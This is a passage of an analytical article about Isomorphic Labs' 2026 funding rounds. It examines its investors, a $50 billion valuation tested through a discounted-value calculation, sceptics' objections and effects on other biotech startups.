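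Greenoaks and Sequoia had the opposite interest, so a price they accepted deserves more weight than one agreed between Alphabet and Thrive, which was already a shareholder. According to Quartz (2026), Hassabis told Bloomberg that the company deliberately returned to Thrive for the May round because "we didn't want to spend months road-showing". As a result, fewer potential investors had a chance to dispute the valuation.

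Alphabet's stake also affects how other investors will get their money back. Very few companies could buy a $50 billion drug developer, so investors will most likely have to sell their shares after a stock listing, which a controlling shareholder could delay indefinitely. Hassabis told Bloomberg that a full separation from Alphabet was "definitely one of the options", Quartz reported. Investors may have negotiated firmer promises in private.

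### Technology investors looking for a way into biotech

Zercher also told BioSpace that rounds like these "give tech capital a place to go in biotech". He called the division of labour with the rest of the industry "probably a healthy split".

The size of the rounds supports him. A venture firm with billions to invest can't easily put it into ordinary platform companies, whose median round was $22 million in the first half of 2026. Investing $5 billion at that rate would take about 227 rounds, and the firm would have to study each company and probably sit on its board. Isomorphic Labs could take the whole sum at once. Its main asset is also a set of AI models, which its investors think they know how to judge.

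A sceptic would say this explains why the money was available but doesn't show that the company deserves it. Investors who need to place large sums may pay too much for stakes in the few companies that can absorb that much money. Almost none of the investors are firms that specialise in drugs, which should be best at spotting a weak programme.

But we can't conclude from the specialists' absence that they considered Isomorphic Labs and turned it down. Dimension's new $800 million fund, for example, couldn't have led a $5 billion round, however much the firm liked the company. It could have invested a smaller amount, but some of the unnamed new investors may be specialists that did so.

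### What governments might want

State-backed funds from Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Britain invested in both rounds, but neither press release quotes anyone from the three funds about their aims.

Britain's interest is the easiest to guess, because Isomorphic Labs has its headquarters in London and employs scientists that governments like to keep in the country. A British stake might also give ministers some influence if Alphabet wanted to move the work abroad, though a small shareholder usually can't block such a decision.

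Abu Dhabi and Singapore have a weaker strategic reason to invest. The company's other offices are in Lausanne and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so neither Abu Dhabi nor Singapore has gained a laboratory so far. Perhaps the "global infrastructure" that Isomorphic announced in November will include one. Both funds may simply want a good return.

Strategic aims can't explain much of the November round, because the same three funds took part in both rounds and the new investors that led the second were private venture firms.

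### A secure supply of computing

Isomorphic raised the May money to scale up computing, generate more data and build out drug programmes, according to Fortune. It was useful to have secured computing by November, when the crisis at Nvidia worried some AI companies. According to Dina, Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic had "very secure compute pipelines". These presumably depend at least partly on Alphabet, which designs its own AI chips.

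Isomorphic has plenty of computers, which gives it an advantage over a typical startup. In the company's February tests, running an antibody prediction with 1,000 random seeds gave much better results, and only a company with that much computing power can do this routinely.

I doubt it is worth many billions, however.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have computing power, and both are moving into drug development. Isomorphic must also compete with Alphabet's other teams for the company's chips. The scarcest input in drug development is evidence about what works in patients, and more chips can't provide it.

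The timing also rules out the crisis at Nvidia as the reason investors started talks about the round, because the talks began before the crisis. It may still have reassured investors that they had chosen well.

### What a $50 billion price requires

Isomorphic Labs has not disclosed its valuation, but Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure of about $50 billion. A simple calculation, in which every input is an assumption, estimates what the company would have to achieve to be worth that much.

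| Assumption | Value | How realistic it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of programmes | 20 | Hassabis says there are more than 20 |
| Chance of approval for each | 8% | The industry average from the start of Phase 1, which none of these programmes has reached |
| Value of each approved drug | $5 billion on the day of approval | An illustration; a few drugs are worth far more and many are worth less |
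| Time until approval | 8 years | Fast, since trials and review average 10.5 years |
| Discount rate | 10% a year | A round figure for the return investors want |

The expected value of the approved drugs is:

20 × 0.08 × $5 billion = $8 billion

Investors would have to wait eight years for it, so it is worth less today:

$8 billion / 1.10<sup>8</sup> ≈ $3.7 billion

That is about a thirteenth of $50 billion, and less than the company raised in November. The next table changes the assumptions.

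| Change | Value today |
| --- | --- |
| None | $3.7 billion |
| Approval takes 10.5 years | $2.9 billion |
| Partners own half the programmes and leave Isomorphic a fifth of their value | $2.2 billion |
| The chance of approval is 18% | $8.4 billion |
| There are 100 programmes | $18.7 billion |
| There are 100 programmes and the chance of approval is 18% | $42.0 billion |
| Regulators approve all 20 drugs | $46.7 billion |

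The 18% rate depends on the early trial results of AI-discovered drugs holding up. Even if all 20 programmes succeeded, which has never happened to any company with so many, they would be worth slightly less than $50 billion. The investors must therefore be paying mostly for drugs that Isomorphic Labs has not started to design.

Partnership income makes little difference. Deutscher said the company earns money from its technology through research partnerships. If Lilly and Novartis paid all $2.9 billion in milestones after eight years, the payments would be worth about $1.4 billion today. Suppose the company also signed ten new deals every year, each paying $41 million upfront, the average for the Lilly and Novartis deals. At a 10% discount rate, those upfront fees would be worth about $4.1 billion even if they continued forever. Royalties on a very successful drug could be worth more, but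 partners keep most of the profit.

A platform should keep producing programmes, so it's fairer to value a stream of them. Under the original assumptions, each new programme is worth about $187 million when it begins:

0.08 × $5 billion / 1.10<sup>8</sup> ≈ $187 million

At a 10% discount rate, a fixed sum received every year forever is worth ten times that sum. To justify $50 billion, Isomorphic Labs would have to start about 25 programmes a year in addition to its current 20, and own all of them. If each programme had an 18% chance of approval, starting ten a year would be enough. Either way, it would win approval for about two drugs a year, roughly 4% of the FDA's usual total.

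This leaves out the cost of trials, which averages about $94 million per programme in 2013 dollars, or half of the $187 million. Once that is subtracted, the company would need to start just over 50 programmes a year at the 8% success rate, or about 18 at the 18% rate. (Trials cost more per programme at the higher rate because more drugs reach Phase 3.) Doubling the value of each approved drug would more than halve these numbers. The company's cash, which may be around $7 billion, would lower them slightly, while the cost of running the laboratories and computers would raise them.

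So the price is not absurd, but to justify it Isomorphic Labs must become one of the world's more productive drug companies. It could do that with far fewer programmes if its drugs succeeded more often. The calculation therefore depends most on the success rate in patients, which nobody knows yet.

Venture investors often judge a price by whether a small chance of a very large return could justify it. To earn 10% a year for eight years, they need a $50 billion company to be worth about $107 billion at the end, on average. They could accept a four-in-five chance of losing everything if the company would be worth about $536 billion in the remaining case. Greenoaks and Sequoia had already invested in an AI company worth more than that, so such an outcome may not have seemed far-fetched to them. But investors can easily justify any price this way by adjusting their estimate of one small probability.

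### The case against, and the replies

The most obvious objection to investing in Isomorphic Labs is that it has never tested a drug in people. According to *Pharma Races to Scale AI as Billions Flow into Drug Discovery*, an article in the biotechnology magazine GEN, AI and biotech analyst Andrii Buvailo offered two interpretations of the May round. Thrive and Alphabet might believe so strongly in the platform that they wanted to buy before clinical results changed its price. Or investors might have stopped caring about clinical proof, in which case "we are watching capital chase computational promise on its own terms".

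Dov Gertz, who runs the AI drug company Converge Bio, takes a view close to Buvailo's first interpretation. He doesn't expect a drug designed by generative AI to reach patients for another seven years, but he told his readers that anyone who waits for the first approval will probably miss the best opportunities. Gertz sells this technology, so he has a commercial interest in persuading people not to wait.

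Investing before the first trial results is a bargain only if the investor knows something that the price doesn't already reflect. Suppose the results have a one-in-four chance of raising the company's value to $150 billion and a three-in-four chance of cutting it to $17 billion. The average is about $50 billion, so someone who invests at a $50 billion valuation gains nothing on average. Greenoaks and Sequoia may have had such information, since they could presumably ask to see the preclinical data.

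Sceptics also object that the company keeps its models to itself. Scientific American reported that it has no plans to reveal the "secret sauce". The usual reply is that secrecy protects the investment, and Buntz wrote that it gives the company a moat. That's true only if competitors can't match the models on their own, and they have already done so on public tests of binding affinity. Isomorphic Labs could answer the objection without releasing its models if one of its partners published the results of a test like the one GSK ran on Chai's models.

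Some investors doubt that any model is worth so much. Jory Bell of Playground Global told GEN that "the special sauce" is in the data. Rohan Ganesh of Obvious Ventures said that an accurate model is "meaningless" unless it changes the pace or odds of success in the clinic. Both have invested in competing approaches, but Ganesh's standard is the right one, and Isomorphic Labs hasn't had a chance to meet it.

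Simon Barnett of Dimension raised a different danger, that the leading AI laboratories might take over the work of platform companies. Isomorphic Labs is better protected than most because its parent company also owns one of those laboratories, but it would still suffer if OpenAI or Anthropic made good molecular design cheap for everyone.

In the week after the record round, investors told Eluri that a company could no longer get funding just by calling itself an AI company. That is consistent with the size of the round. If investors have become pickier about AI companies, they will put more into the few they trust, and Isomorphic Labs has the best-known name in the field. But the same investors also said they wanted companies with drugs in trials, so they made an exception for Isomorphic. Whether the exception was wise depends largely on how much DeepMind's success with protein structures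 predicts success with drugs.

On balance, the sceptics are more convincing about what Isomorphic Labs has demonstrated. The investors may still have made a reasonable bet, even without proof, if the possible gain is large enough. The company executives' claim that the approach is "proven" is harder to defend.

### A refuge from the turmoil, or the same enthusiasm for AI

Some of the money might have come from investors who were nervous about chips and data centers and wanted something safer. Demand for drugs doesn't depend on whether AI companies can pay for their computers, and sick people still need medicine in a recession.

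But Isomorphic Labs is a strange choice for investors who want safety. Its shareholders can't easily sell, its first profits are probably a decade away, and rising interest rates hurt companies like it more than most. In November, a frightened investor could instead earn about 5% a year on US government bonds.

The investors' other purchases suggest enthusiasm for AI. Greenoaks and Sequoia had also helped to lead a $65 billion round for Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Feedbagel's *Demis Hassabis raises $2.1 billion for Isomorphic Labs*, a page of technology news summaries. Sequoia was interested in Isomorphic before investors were looking for shelter from an AI selloff. When its partner Stephanie Zhan interviewed Jaderberg for the 2025 podcast, she called it one of her favourite episodes.

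A milder version of the refuge theory is more plausible. An investor who already has a lot of money in Anthropic might like a company that profits from better AI but doesn't depend on selling chatbots or renting out data centers. Buying a stake in Isomorphic Labs would spread that investor's risk while keeping the money in AI. The turmoil would have made the company a little more attractive to such an investor, but it wouldn't have been the main reason to invest.

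The best test of whether investors saw Isomorphic Labs as a refuge or bought it out of enthusiasm for AI would be a long slump in AI shares while biotech shares held steady. Its share price should hold or rise if they wanted a refuge, and fall along with other AI companies' if they were enthusiastic about AI. A new round or a private sale of existing shares would reveal the price, though it would be hard to interpret if the company's first clinical results arrived at the same time. The next investments by Greenoaks and Sequoia would also help answer the question. Investors seeking safety would put more into ordinary drug companies and less into AI, while enthusiasts would keep investing in both AI laboratories and AI drug companies.

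### Whether other startups lost out

The two rounds together raised as much as about 320 median platform rounds. If most of that money would otherwise have gone to other drug startups, Isomorphic Labs greatly harmed the rest of the field.

It seems unlikely that the money would otherwise have gone to small biotechs. Alphabet would hardly have divided its share among them. The state funds and most of the venture firms that Isomorphic named invest mainly in technology or across the whole economy, and might well have bought more shares in AI companies instead. The article *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* described the backers as growth investors betting that computers can shorten the path to trials. Such an investor wouldn't necessarily want a small company with a promising molecule and no special computing.

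There is also evidence that Isomorphic Labs' rounds did not take money away from other biotech companies. Early-stage funding was already falling in the first quarter of 2026, before the May round. Venture funding for biopharma companies other than Isomorphic rose 18% in the first half of the year. Sequoia and Thrive invested in both Isomorphic and Chai, a rival AI drug company.

Isomorphic Labs probably did draw some investment away from other startups. GV regularly funds young drug companies, and Andreessen Horowitz has a team that invests in biotech. If a tenth of the November round would otherwise have gone to other startups, they lost $500 million, enough for about 23 median platform rounds. Isomorphic Labs can also outbid small companies for chemists and machine-learning researchers, which might hurt them more than the lost investment.

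Isomorphic's results could in turn affect whether technology investors fund biotech in later years. If its first drugs do well, those investors may look for similar companies. If the drugs fail, they could leave biotech altogether, and smaller AI drug companies that received none of the $7.1 billion would find it harder to raise money.
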